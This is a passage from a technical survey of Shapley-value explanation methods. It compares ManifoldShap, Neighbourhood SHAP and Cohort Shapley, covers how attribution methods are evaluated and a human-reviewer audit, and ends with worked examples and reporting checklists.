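As before, "do" means that someone sets the features in the coalition by hand. If this leaves the distribution of the other features unchanged, v(S) is the average output over the marginal hybrids that fall in Z. If some features cause others, setting one can shift the distribution of the rest, and the absent values must be drawn from the shifted distribution. When Z is the whole input space, the method reduces to interventional Shapley.

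To calculate v(S), let q be the density of the completed input after someone sets the coalition's features, and let Q be the probability that this input falls in Z. Restricting the average to Z removes the density outside Z and divides the density inside by Q, so that the total is 1 again. Therefore

v(S) = (1/Q) ∫_Z f(u)·q(u) du = E[f(X)·1_Z(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] / P(X in Z | do(X_S = x_S))

where 1_Z(u) is 1 if u lies in Z and 0 otherwise. In practice, a classifier ĝ estimates whether an input lies in Z. With sampled hybrids h_1, …, h_K, the estimate is

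v(S) ≈ Σ f(h_k)·ĝ(h_k) / Σ ĝ(h_k)

The numerator resembles Random Joint Baseline Shapley but uses the classifier's output instead of the density. The denominator turns the weighted sum into an average, so adding a constant to the model shifts every v(S) equally and leaves the attributions unchanged.

In the example with two binary features that match 98% of the time, let Z contain only the common inputs (0,0) and (1,1). The explicand is (1,1) and the model f returns the first feature. With neither feature known, the average output on Z is 0.5. With only the first known, the possible hybrids are (1,0) and (1,1). The first of these is outside Z, which leaves an output of 1. With only the second known, the same thing happens to (0,1), and the output is again 1. The attributions are

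φ_1 = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

φ_2 = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

ManifoldShap also assigns (0.25, 0.25) to the model g, which returns the second feature, because g agrees with f on Z. Marginal Shapley gave (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g, which shows which feature each model uses. ManifoldShap's attributions don't show this, and neither can those of any other method that satisfies efficiency and depends only on the outputs at these two inputs.

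### Choosing the region

One option is to keep every input whose density exceeds a threshold τ. A sensible τ depends on the units and the number of features, so Taufiq and colleagues prefer to fix a share of the data, such as 99%, and use the highest τ that still keeps that share.

No other region that holds as much of the data has a smaller volume than the density region. Density is at least τ in any part found only in the density region and at most τ in any part found only in another region, so that other region needs at least as much volume to hold the same share. But volume depends on how the analyst records the features, so taking the logarithm of income can change which hybrids the density region contains.

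Estimating the density is hard when there are many features. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each data point and adds up the bumps. Its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of rows and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many rows with two features, and more than 11,000 times as many with 50. For data with many features, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder, which provides a lower bound on the log density. They set the threshold using held-out rows. With 1,000 of these rows and a 99% region, about ten fall below the threshold.

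An analyst can also define Z without estimating the density, by training a classifier to distinguish real rows from rows with randomly altered features. Z is then the set of inputs that the classifier labels as real.

The exact boundary of Z can greatly affect the attributions. Suppose the two mismatched inputs in the example have probabilities p(0,1) = 0.011 and p(1,0) = 0.009. With a threshold of 0.012, both lie outside Z and the attributions for f are (0.25, 0.25). With a threshold of 0.010, (0,1) is inside Z. When only the second feature is known, about half of the draws now produce this input, so v({2}) falls from 1 to 0.5 and the attributions become (0.50, 0.00). Including an input that makes up 1.1% of the data thus moves all of the second feature's credit to the first. Hybrids inside Z are weighted by how often the marginal distribution produces them, which can be far more often than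 they occur in the data.

### Sampling by rejection

The ratio formula still has to be applied to 2^n coalitions, so Taufiq and colleagues also give a sampling algorithm. To estimate the attribution for feature i, it repeats four steps:

1. Put the features in a random order, and let S be the features that come before i.
2. Keep the explicand's values for S and i, and draw values for the other features. If the hybrid falls outside Z, draw again until one falls inside.
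3. Do the same with only S fixed, so that i also receives a drawn value.
4. Run the model on the two accepted hybrids and subtract the second output from the first.

The average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of φ_i for the region in use. Finding an acceptable hybrid takes 1/Q draws on average. Rejected draws take little compute because they never go through the model, but Q can be very small when many features depend on each other.

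If the draws come from a limited set of background rows, perhaps none will produce an acceptable hybrid, and then the loop never ends. Including the explicand in the background prevents this, because its own row always works. But if it is the only row that works, all features get equal credit, as they can with exact matching for Conditional Shapley. A classifier that is too good at recognising hybrids could have the same effect by rejecting all of them.

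### What the restriction guarantees

Suppose two models differ by at most e on Z. Every v(S) is an average of outputs on Z, so its values for the two models also differ by at most e, whatever the models output elsewhere. ManifoldShap is therefore subspace T-robust on Z with T = 1. The same is true on any region that contains Z, but not in general on a smaller one.

Strong T-robustness requires a density threshold. If |f1(u) − f2(u)|·p(u) is at most e everywhere, and every input in Z has density above τ, the models differ by at most e/τ on Z. Their averages then also differ by at most e/τ, so T = 1/τ.

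This guarantee can be weak. For two independent standard Gaussian features, the 99% region has a threshold of about 0.0016, so T is about 630, and for the 99.9% region it is about 6,300. Joint Baseline Shapley has T = 1, but its values are smaller because they contain the factor p. At an explicand with density τ, a change of e in f(x)·p(x) is the same relative change as e/τ in f(x).

Both guarantees apply only to explicands inside Z. A 99% region leaves out one person in a hundred. These people have unusual combinations of features and may have particular reason to want an explanation.

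Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among robust value functions that average the model's output over some distribution, none is closer to interventional Shapley than ManifoldShap. They measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a value function's distribution gives any probability to inputs outside Z, adding a large constant to the model's output there can change v(S) by any amount. A robust value function must therefore give those inputs zero probability. The interventional distribution gives them 1 − Q, so the distance is at least 1 − Q. ManifoldShap achieves this minimum because it multiplies the density inside Z by 1/Q, which adds exactly 1 − Q to the probability of Z.

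Other distributions achieve it too, such as one that leaves the density inside Z unchanged and places all the missing probability on the explicand. A better argument for rescaling is that, among all distributions confined to Z, only the rescaled one minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the interventional distribution. It may still not be very close to the interventional distribution. In the two-feature example with one feature known, Q is ½, and so is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

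### Unused and interchangeable features

ManifoldShap satisfies linearity, and for explicands in Z the attributions add up to

f(x) − E[f(X) | X in Z]

The reference is the average prediction for the data inside Z. If Z excludes a few people with very high salaries, the average leaves out their predictions.

The dummy property needs an extra condition. Taufiq and colleagues prove it for the marginal case when Z is a box (each feature has its own permitted range) and the unused feature's range covers all its values in the data. The unused feature then drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. More generally, the property holds whenever changing this feature never moves an input into or out of Z.

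A box can exclude extreme values of single features but not unusual combinations of ordinary values. The regions that motivate the method, such as a narrow ellipse around correlated data, do not meet the condition.

Taufiq and colleagues defend the credit that unused features receive in such cases. They multiply f by 1_Z to get a model that equals f on Z and zero elsewhere. The new model depends on every feature that affects whether an input belongs to Z. They argue that giving such a feature zero credit would be misleading, because the two models are identical on Z. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about the model's behaviour on Z, but less convincing for an auditor who can read the code and see that f never uses the feature.

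Symmetry also depends on the region Z. Two features with equal values in the explicand get equal credit if swapping them does not change f on Z and both the density and Z are symmetric in them. If the density is symmetric, a region defined by a density threshold is too.

### Between marginal and conditional attributions

The size of the region determines how far ManifoldShap departs from Marginal Shapley. Suppose two standard Gaussian features are correlated, the model returns the first, and the explicand is (2,2). For regions that contain different shares of the data, the attributions are:

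| Method | Correlation 0.85 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| ManifoldShap, 99.9% region | (1.59, 0.41) | (1.07, 0.93) |
| ManifoldShap, 99% region | (1.44, 0.56) | (1.04, 0.96) |
| ManifoldShap, 90% region | (1.20, 0.80) | (1.01, 0.99) |
| Conditional Shapley | (1.15, 0.85) | (1.01, 0.99) |

The differences come from the coalition that contains only the second feature. For this coalition, marginal Shapley averages over all values of the first feature and gets 0. With a correlation of 0.85, the 99% region contains only values between about 0.5 and 2.9, which average 1.13 under the marginal distribution. The conditional average is 1.7. At a correlation of 0.99, the region is so narrow that how the method weights the values inside it makes little difference.

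Taufiq and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with this model and a region containing about 99% of the data. As the correlation rose, the attributions for the unused feature spread away from zero, but less than those from Conditional Shapley. At a correlation of 0.99, the two methods gave very similar results.

Another experiment used smaller regions on data in which the second feature closely followed the sine of the first. The model again returned the first feature and ignored the second. When the region covered everything, the results matched Marginal Shapley. When it covered 90% or 85% of the data, the ignored feature's attributions were more spread out but stayed closer to zero than the conditional Shapley attributions. At 80%, they no longer centred on zero. Shrinking the region protects the attributions against more changes to the model, but it also gives more credit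 to features the model ignores.

Sarpong and Commey say that Frye and colleagues compute the interventional quantity using only on-manifold completions. That description fits ManifoldShap better. Frye and colleagues estimate the conditional distribution, which also changes the weight given to each plausible completion.

### Tests with altered models

Taufiq and colleagues ran a simulation with two Gaussian features that had a correlation of 0.85. At 4% of the 500 points, ManifoldShap gave the larger attribution to the feature that the original model ignores. Random Joint Baseline Shapley did so at about 20% of the points, and Conditional Shapley at over 30%.

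After the researchers altered the model off the data, the figure for ManifoldShap rose from 4% to about 10%, still the lowest of any method. If the explanation had used exactly the region where the model was unchanged, the attributions for explicands in that region could not have changed. The rise therefore probably reflects errors in estimating the region or the averages.

A similar test used a classifier that predicted 1 when the first of two features exceeded ½. The two features had a correlation of 0.9. Altered versions of the classifier were at least 99.5% accurate. Even for the original classifier, conditional Shapley ranked the second feature, which the classifier did not use, first at roughly a quarter of the points. After the largest alteration, interventional Shapley had the largest errors. Most of ManifoldShap's errors were between −0.2 and 0.2, on a scale where absolute attributions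 add up to 1.

In the tests on the COMPAS and Communities and Crime data, the altered models used race only for realistic inputs. Interventional, conditional and density-weighted Shapley values all ranked an artificial column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 test rows in each dataset and always gave the artificial columns zero, which suggests that these columns had little effect on which hybrids fell inside the region.

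Here, however, the same classifier defined both the region where the model's behaviour changed and the region used in the explanation. The result confirms that ManifoldShap ignores the model's behaviour outside Z, but it does not test what happens when Z is wrong. Changing the model's behaviour at points that the classifier mistakes for real data would be a harder test.

The simulation with 50 correlated features, where the second feature affects the model only where there are no data, also has versions with 100, 200 and 500 features. ManifoldShap ranked the first feature highest for more than 80% of explicands in every case, while Conditional and Random Joint Baseline Shapley did so for fewer than half. Interventional Shapley ranked the second feature highest for more than 90%. Conditional Shapley's results worsened as the number of features grew, because it divided the credit among more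 correlated features.

ManifoldShap is also less sensitive to errors in the estimated density. In the version with 50 features, it ranked the first feature highest for 79.9%, 78.5% and 80.2% of explicands with density estimates from 10, 50 and 200 rounds of training, and for 81.0% with the true density. Random Joint Baseline Shapley did so for at most 17.5%, even with the true density.

ManifoldShap uses the density estimate only to decide whether an input is above or below the threshold. If the estimated density is ten times too high everywhere, the threshold taken from held-out rows is also ten times too high, and the region stays the same. Any estimate that ranks inputs correctly gives the correct region. For over 98% of points in the example where the model's output and the density cancel out, ManifoldShap gave the top rank to the feature the model uses.

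These experiments test the method on mathematical formulas rather than trained models, so they do not show how well it handles ordinary extrapolation errors. They also treat the unaltered model's interventional attributions as correct, which a supporter of Conditional Shapley would dispute.

### Giving more weight to nearby references

Another way to avoid strange hybrids is to use baselines that resemble the explicand. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call their version Neighbourhood SHAP. It fills in absent features from reference rows r_k, as Marginal Shapley does, but takes a weighted average:

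v(S) = Σ w_k·f(x_S, r_k,rest) / Σ w_k, with w_k = exp(−d_k²/σ²)

Here d_k is the distance between the row and the explicand, measured on the absent features. Aas and colleagues use similar weights to estimate Conditional Shapley, but measure distance on the known features. In Neighbourhood SHAP, d_k is also the distance between the hybrid and the explicand, since the two differ only in the absent features.

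Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the effect with data that lie on a ring. On a circle of radius 1, the explicand (1,0) and the reference (0,1) produce the hybrids (1,1) and (0,0), neither of which is on the circle. A reference 0.1 away from the explicand can only produce hybrids within 0.1 of the explicand. In tests on real data, classifiers were much worse at telling hybrids from real rows when σ was small. They also explained an altered model's predictions for ten people in the COMPAS data. The artificial column had no effect on the Neighbourhood SHAP values, and race received a larger share than under Kernel SHAP.

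The exponential weights never reach zero, so a large enough change to the model far from the data can still alter the attributions by any amount. Nearness also helps little with binary features, because a single swap can produce an impossible combination of values.

Whether a feature the model doesn't use gets zero attribution depends on whether each row keeps the same weight across coalitions. The formula in the main text compares only the absent features, so the weights change from one coalition to the next. In their supplement, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe the result as a weighted average of single-baseline Shapley values, which requires fixed weights. In the two-feature example with σ = 1 and the model f, fixed weights based on both features give (0.12, 0). Weights that change with the coalition give (0.20, −0.07), so the unused second feature gets a negative attribution. Ghalebikesabi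 and colleagues point out that Shapley's axioms hold for any value function, but this does not guarantee the dummy property for the model.

Neighbourhood SHAP also changes what the attributions measure. They add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for similar inputs, rather than for all inputs. For one hot day in a bike-rental dataset, temperature had a positive attribution under ordinary SHAP and a negative one under Neighbourhood SHAP with small σ. Rentals rise with temperature across the whole dataset (correlation 0.47), but among days about as hot as this one the correlation was −0.08. Both signs can be right, because ordinary SHAP compares the day with all days and Neighbourhood SHAP compares it with other hot days.

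The user has to choose σ. A very large value gives Marginal Shapley, and as σ approaches zero, all attributions shrink to zero because the references become identical to the explicand. Small values also make the estimates less stable where data are sparse. Euclidean distance becomes less meaningful with many features. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions against σ, which requires no further model evaluations because a new σ changes only the weights.

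### Using only observed cases

Cohort Shapley uses only predictions for actual cases in the dataset, so it creates no hybrids. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) define v(S) as the average prediction over a cohort, which is all the cases in the dataset that are similar to the explicand on every feature in S. The cohort always contains at least the explicand, and it shrinks as more features become known. "Similar" means equal for a binary feature, and for a continuous one it can mean within a distance chosen by someone who knows the subject.

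If "similar" means equal for every feature, the result is Conditional Shapley computed from the dataset itself. For a dataset with the same proportions as the two-feature example, the attributions for model f are (0.26, 0.24). Allowing a tolerance helps with continuous features, where exact matches are rare, but the full coalition's value can then be an average over several similar cases, which may not equal f(x).

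Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, describe a model with three binary features that outputs 1 only for the input (1,1,0). If that input is impossible, the model outputs 0 for every possible input, and Cohort Shapley gives zero to all three features. Baseline Shapley can still give nonzero attributions. For the explicand (0,0,0) and the baseline (1,1,1), which both have an output of 0, the attributions are (−1/6, −1/6, 1/3). They are nonzero only because Baseline Shapley evaluates the model at (1,1,0), an impossible hybrid of the explicand and the baseline.

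The 2019 paper compares Baseline Shapley and Cohort Shapley on one area in the Boston Housing data, for which the model predicted a house value of 28.38. The baseline was the average of all 506 areas. Crime rate was the most important feature under Baseline Shapley but among the least important under Cohort Shapley. Mase and colleagues attribute the difference to a hybrid of the area and the baseline that was far from any real area, for which the model predicted only 14.17.

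The share of land zoned for large lots showed the opposite pattern. The model hardly used it, and Baseline Shapley gave it zero attribution. Cohort Shapley gave it a large attribution because areas with many large lots also have fewer residents whom the dataset classes as lower-status, and the model did use that feature.

Mase and colleagues consider it an advantage to credit unused features when checking for discrimination, since a model can disadvantage a group without using the protected feature. They add that a large attribution is a reason to investigate further, not proof of discrimination. Cohort Shapley works from predictions without access to the model, so Mase and colleagues could use it to explain the proprietary COMPAS risk scores and to compute attributions for race, which the algorithm did not use.

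The main weakness is that cohorts shrink quickly as features are added. In the Boston comparison, two areas counted as similar on a feature if their values differed by less than a tenth of the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles. If each such condition kept a fifth of the areas and the features were independent, the cohort would shrink from 506 to about 101, 20, 4 and then only the explicand. Features added after that would contribute nothing. Dependence between features slows the shrinkage, but with 13 features many cohorts are still likely to be very small. Mase and colleagues accept that averages over a few cases can be imprecise, but consider them more reliable than predictions for extreme or impossible inputs.

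### Data on a thin surface

Restricting the model to a region is hardest when the data lie on a surface with no thickness. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers data spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, where the two features are always equal. It proves that, for a class of piecewise constant models, interventional SHAP values give no information about the model's outputs on the data. One can choose the outputs off the diagonal so that models that behave differently on it get the same attributions.

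ManifoldShap cannot use the diagonal as Z. If one feature is known and the other is drawn from its marginal distribution, the probability that they match exactly is zero, so the ratio formula would divide by zero. Z therefore has to be a band around the diagonal, and most of that band still contains no data. Changes to the model inside the band can affect the attributions. Narrowing the band brings the method closer to Conditional Shapley and makes acceptable hybrids harder to find.

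Another approach treats the coordinates of the surface as the players in the game. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) does this for radar images. It maps each image to a small number of coordinates, computes their Shapley values, and distributes these over the pixels. Despite the similar name, the method does not restrict the model to a region. Mixing coordinates from two images still creates a hybrid, and whether it corresponds to a realistic image depends on the mapping.

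## How can one tell which value function is better?

The value functions described so far can give different attributions for the same prediction, and researchers usually defend their choice with experiments. Most of these experiments need either a rule for removing features or a set of correct attributions to compare with, and the choice of rule or reference attributions largely determines which value function does better. Studies with human users avoid this problem, but they measure whether explanations help people rather than whether the explanations are correct.

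### Deletion tests

A deletion test, like the one on ImageNet, removes features in order of attribution, highest first. An insertion test starts from an empty input and puts the features back in the same order. Both tests need replacement values for the missing features, so choosing how to delete features means choosing a value function. If the replacements come from a baseline, each output is a value v(S) from Baseline Shapley. If they come from random rows of the data, the average output is a value from Marginal Shapley.

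How important a feature appears in a test can depend heavily on how the test replaces it. In the example with two binary features that match 98% of the time, suppose the model returns the first feature and the explicand is (1,1). Replacing the first feature with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but drawing its replacement from its distribution given the second feature lowers the output by only 0.02 on average.

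The result also depends on which quantity the tester tracks. In the ImageNet comparison by Yeh and colleagues, Joint Baseline Shapley did better when the test tracked f·p, and Baseline Shapley did better when it tracked f.

A test can even conflict with the property a method is meant to have. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) requires attributions to be supported by the data distribution, and criticises SHAP for failing this requirement. Yet it ranks methods by deletion and insertion scores, which it computes by filling masked features with standard normal draws that ignore any dependence between features. SHAP's average insertion score was worse than a random ranking's, but this may be due as much to the noise-filled inputs as to SHAP itself.

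Infidelity, another common score, has the same difficulty in a form that one can calculate. It changes the explicand by a random vector I and compares the actual change in output with the change that the attributions φ predict:

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Sarpong and Commey quote a formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity, which depends on the distribution of the perturbation I. Take the model f = x1, and suppose I always changes both features by the same amount, as would happen in data where they always match. Every φ with φ_1 + φ_2 = 1 then has a perfect score, so infidelity cannot distinguish between these attributions. If I changes the features independently, which breaks the match in the data, only (1, 0) has a perfect score, and this is the attribution that Marginal Shapley would give.

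Retraining is one way to avoid off-manifold inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that when accuracy drops after features are deleted, the cause may be lost information or that the altered inputs differ from the training data. Its method, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new model on the altered data before measuring accuracy. In one check, only 4 of 16 features were informative, and a deliberately bad ranking put them last. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the test had removed the 12 uninformative features. Without retraining, it fell sooner, which made the bad ranking look better than it was.

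ROAR's drawback is that it tests a different model from the one that needs explaining, as *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) notes. This is a serious problem when features are correlated. If the label equals the first of the two binary features, a model retrained without that feature uses the second and is still right 98% of the time. Accuracy falls to 50% only when both are removed. The result measures how much information the data contain, and hardly depends on which feature the original model used.

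Retraining also introduces artefacts. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), work on a later method called ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted area can leak the class. If a test blacks out a bird, a retrained model may recognise the outline. ROAD fills the gap with estimated pixels instead of retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone, partly because the structure of the data affects the scores regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) finds that even high confidence after insertion proves little, since black images with no content can produce it.

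Axioms do not make up for the limits of these tests. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) examined a language model for which the attributions did not add up to the required total. Their ranking still beat random rankings on 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion, and the size of the error in the total correlated only weakly with these results. Conversely, the paper cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods satisfying linearity and efficiency, including SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at tasks such as finding spurious features.

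### Experiments that assume the answer

Another kind of experiment compares attributions with known correct values. Taufiq and colleagues use interventional Shapley values as the correct ones, so the credit that Conditional Shapley gives to features the model doesn't use is an error by definition.

Studies of Conditional Shapley make the opposite assumption. Olsen and colleagues simulate Gaussian data, for which they can calculate the true conditional values to any precision, and report each method's mean absolute error. Olsen and Christensen state that they will not consider marginal values. Measuring error against the true conditional values is a sensible way to compare estimators of those values, but it provides no evidence that they are the right target.

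The two-feature example shows the circularity. For the model that returns the first feature, the marginal attributions are (0.5, 0) and the conditional ones are (0.26, 0.24). If either set is taken as the truth, the method that produced it has no error and the other method has an average absolute error of 0.24.

Benchmarks with artificial models also depend on the choice of baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025) builds small models whose workings are known exactly, but it still calculates the correct attributions relative to a baseline. A method that uses a different baseline can therefore score worse even if its attributions are correct for that baseline.

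Planted shortcuts give a more reliable test of whether an attribution method finds what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who insert a known clue into the training texts, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks it near the top. This protocol cannot show whether a feature that merely predicts the clue should share the credit.

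### An audit with human reviewers

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tests the usual scores against the behaviour of people who review risky cases. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews. The cases came from five datasets, covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud, and the models were logistic regression and boosted decision trees.

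For each case, participants saw the model's score and usually an explanation, which consisted of a chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The value function used to compute the attributions varied at random, but the display format stayed the same.

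The audit compared eight variants. Its "marginal" variant draws the absent features together, as Marginal Shapley does elsewhere in the literature, while its confusingly named "joint-marginal" variant draws each absent feature independently. The last three columns are odds ratios. For confidence and accuracy, a value above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than the average explanation.

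| Variant | Source of absent values | Deletion score, lower is better | Insertion score, higher is better | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | all zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | any value in a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | the data, drawn together | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
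| Joint-marginal | the data, drawn independently | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | rows similar to the explicand | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | altered inputs with a target prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the worst clarity rating. The filtered conditional variant had the best insertion score, but participants also found it confusing. The marginal, joint-marginal and conditional variants, which researchers argue about most, had the same deletion score to two decimals. In a statistical model that controlled for case difficulty and reviewer experience, none of the standard scores predicted greater clarity or confidence.

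The joint-marginal variant was the clearest. Yet of the three variants that sample real values without filtering by prediction, it strays furthest from the data, because it breaks the links among all absent features as well as their links with the known ones. The uniform variant ignores the data even more and was rated poorly, however, so unrealistic inputs are not what makes an explanation clear. The joint-marginal variant's lead over the marginal variant, 1.52 to 1.18, is also uncertain, since the gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, assuming the two estimates are independent.

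No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline variants made participants markedly more confident. The audit describes this as a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions. However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the conditional variant runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.4, so the audit could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

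The comparison is harder to interpret because neural networks predicted the attributions, to save time, and their accuracy varied. They found the same top feature as a slower reference calculation in 80% of cases for the marginal variant but only 63% for the conditional one. Participants shown a conditional explanation therefore often saw a poor approximation of it. The audit left out ManifoldShap and causal variants because they required too much computation, and it did not include density weighting.

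### The value functions side by side

No test ranks the value functions for every purpose, so in practice one chooses among them by their known properties. In the table, a "dummy" is a feature that the model f does not use.

| Value function | What it explains | Dependence on outputs away from the data | Dummy property | Sum of attributions | What one must estimate | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
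| Baseline Shapley | difference from one reference input | full | yes | f(x) − f(x') | nothing | arbitrary baseline, extrapolation |
| Marginal Shapley | difference from the average, with inputs set by hand | full | yes | f(x) − E[f(X)] | an average over background rows | extrapolation |
| Conditional Shapley | what the known values reveal about the prediction | none at impossible inputs, some at rare ones | no | f(x) − E[f(X)] | a conditional average for every coalition | credit for unused correlated features |
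| Joint Baseline Shapley | output times density | limited by the density | no | f(x)·p(x) − f(x')·p(x') | density at the hybrids | credit for changing the density |
| Random Joint Baseline Shapley | the same, averaged over baselines | limited by the density | no | f(x)·p(x) − E[f(B)·p(B)] | density and an average | credit for changing the density |
| ManifoldShap | difference from the average inside a region Z | none outside Z | only if the feature does not affect membership of Z | f(x) − E[f(X) given X in Z] | the region and an average | sensitivity to the boundary of Z |

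### A procedure for a given case

An analyst can still find out whether the choice matters for a particular model and explicand:

1. State the question: what the model does with an entry (Marginal Shapley), what the entry reveals about the prediction (Conditional Shapley), or what makes a case typical of its class (density weighting).
2. Count the hybrids in low-density regions. Estimate the density, find the threshold below which 1% of held-out real rows fall, and calculate the share of hybrids below it. A share far above 1% means that the calculation relies on extrapolation.
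3. Compute at least two value functions. They should differ in how they treat dependence, because Baseline and Marginal Shapley can agree while relying on the same unrealistic hybrids.
4. Look for the cause of any disagreement. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both calculations explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error against a longer run. After that, train a second model with similar test accuracy. If the marginal attributions change a lot and the conditional ones hardly do, extrapolation is the likely cause. If both stay about the same but still differ from each other, the cause is dependence between features.
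5. Report the baseline or reference distribution, the value function and the estimator, along with the disagreement.

Suppose a bank predicts the risk of default from income and debt, each either low or high. People with high incomes usually borrow more, so the two features are correlated. The bank has two models, whose outputs are invented for this example but ordinary. One is a logistic regression without an interaction term. The other is a decision tree with no separate leaf for low-income applicants with high debt, because the training data included too few of them.

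| Income | Debt | Share of applicants | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| high | high | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| high | low | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| low | high | 1% | 35% | 20% |

The applicant has a low income and low debt, and both models predict a 20% risk. The bank wants to tell the applicant how each entry affected this figure, which calls for Marginal Shapley. When only income is known, however, 46% of the marginal draws combine a low income with high debt, a combination that only 1% of applicants have. The bank therefore also computes Conditional Shapley, and ManifoldShap on a region without that combination. The attributions are in percentage points:

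| Value function | Logistic regression: income, debt | Decision tree: income, debt |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 10.4, −4.7 | 7.0, −1.1 |
| Conditional Shapley | 4.3, 1.4 | 4.2, 1.7 |
| ManifoldShap | 7.0, −1.1 | 7.0, −1.1 |

The models agree on 99% of applicants, yet the marginal attribution for debt is four times as large in one as in the other. That difference comes from extrapolation, and it disappears when the bank excludes the rare combination. Under Conditional Shapley, the attribution changes sign in both models, so that change has a different cause. Of the applicants with low debt, 83% have low incomes, so low debt is a sign of higher risk even though it never raises either model's output.

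The bank can safely tell the applicant that low debt did not count against them. It should not say how much low debt helped unless it has more evidence on low-income applicants with high debt. An analyst studying who receives high scores might reasonably prefer the conditional figures.

### What to report

The name "SHAP" alone does not identify which value function was used. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal value function dominates recent work and the most common software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), TreeSHAP, a fast program for tree-based models, offers two methods, and its recent releases use the marginal one by default. The shapr package provides a range of conditional estimators.

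Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist. The items that define the question cover the model and the exact output, the features and any grouping or rescaling, and the baseline or reference distribution. The items on method cover the value function, how coalitions are sampled, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error, including random seeds. The remaining items cover evidence: a check that randomising the model's weights or the labels changes the attributions, at least one score each for faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that might apply. The suggested faithfulness scores include deletion tests and infidelity, which alter the features, so a report should also state how the test replaced or changed them.

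Their example is a credit model with 14 features, in which income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The report specifies the marginal value function and 1,000 reference rows, and warns about the correlation. It also says that the calculation has no sampling error, which is true only for those 1,000 rows.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the people who receive explanations rather than on other researchers. It proposes that whoever provides an explanation add a card stating which conclusions the explanation supports. For instance, a card for a loan refusal advises the applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks and states that this advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.

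In their SHAP example, the age of a 43-year-old patient has an attribution of −0.22 in a model of heart disease. This doesn't imply that similar patients have similar attributions, or that the predicted risk would rise if the patient were older, though a doctor might infer either. In one of their plots, as age increases, its attribution rises among similar patients while the prediction for the patient falls, because the attributions of other features also change.

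The card therefore shows the attributions of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. Two lines around them mark the largest and smallest change in the prediction when age varies and everything else stays fixed. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as an approximate guide to how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning against reading it that way. Günther and colleagues leave user tests to future work, but suggest that cards could help companies meet the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act, which cover both the professionals who use high-risk systems and the people affected by their decisions.

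A card makes one marginal explanation easier to read, but it does not help one choose a value function. Each of its lines comes from changing one feature at a time, which also creates hybrids. In the bank's case, raising the applicant's debt while income stays low raises the predicted risk by 15 percentage points in the logistic regression and not at all in the decision tree. A card for either model would need to add that only 1% of applicants have high debt and low income.
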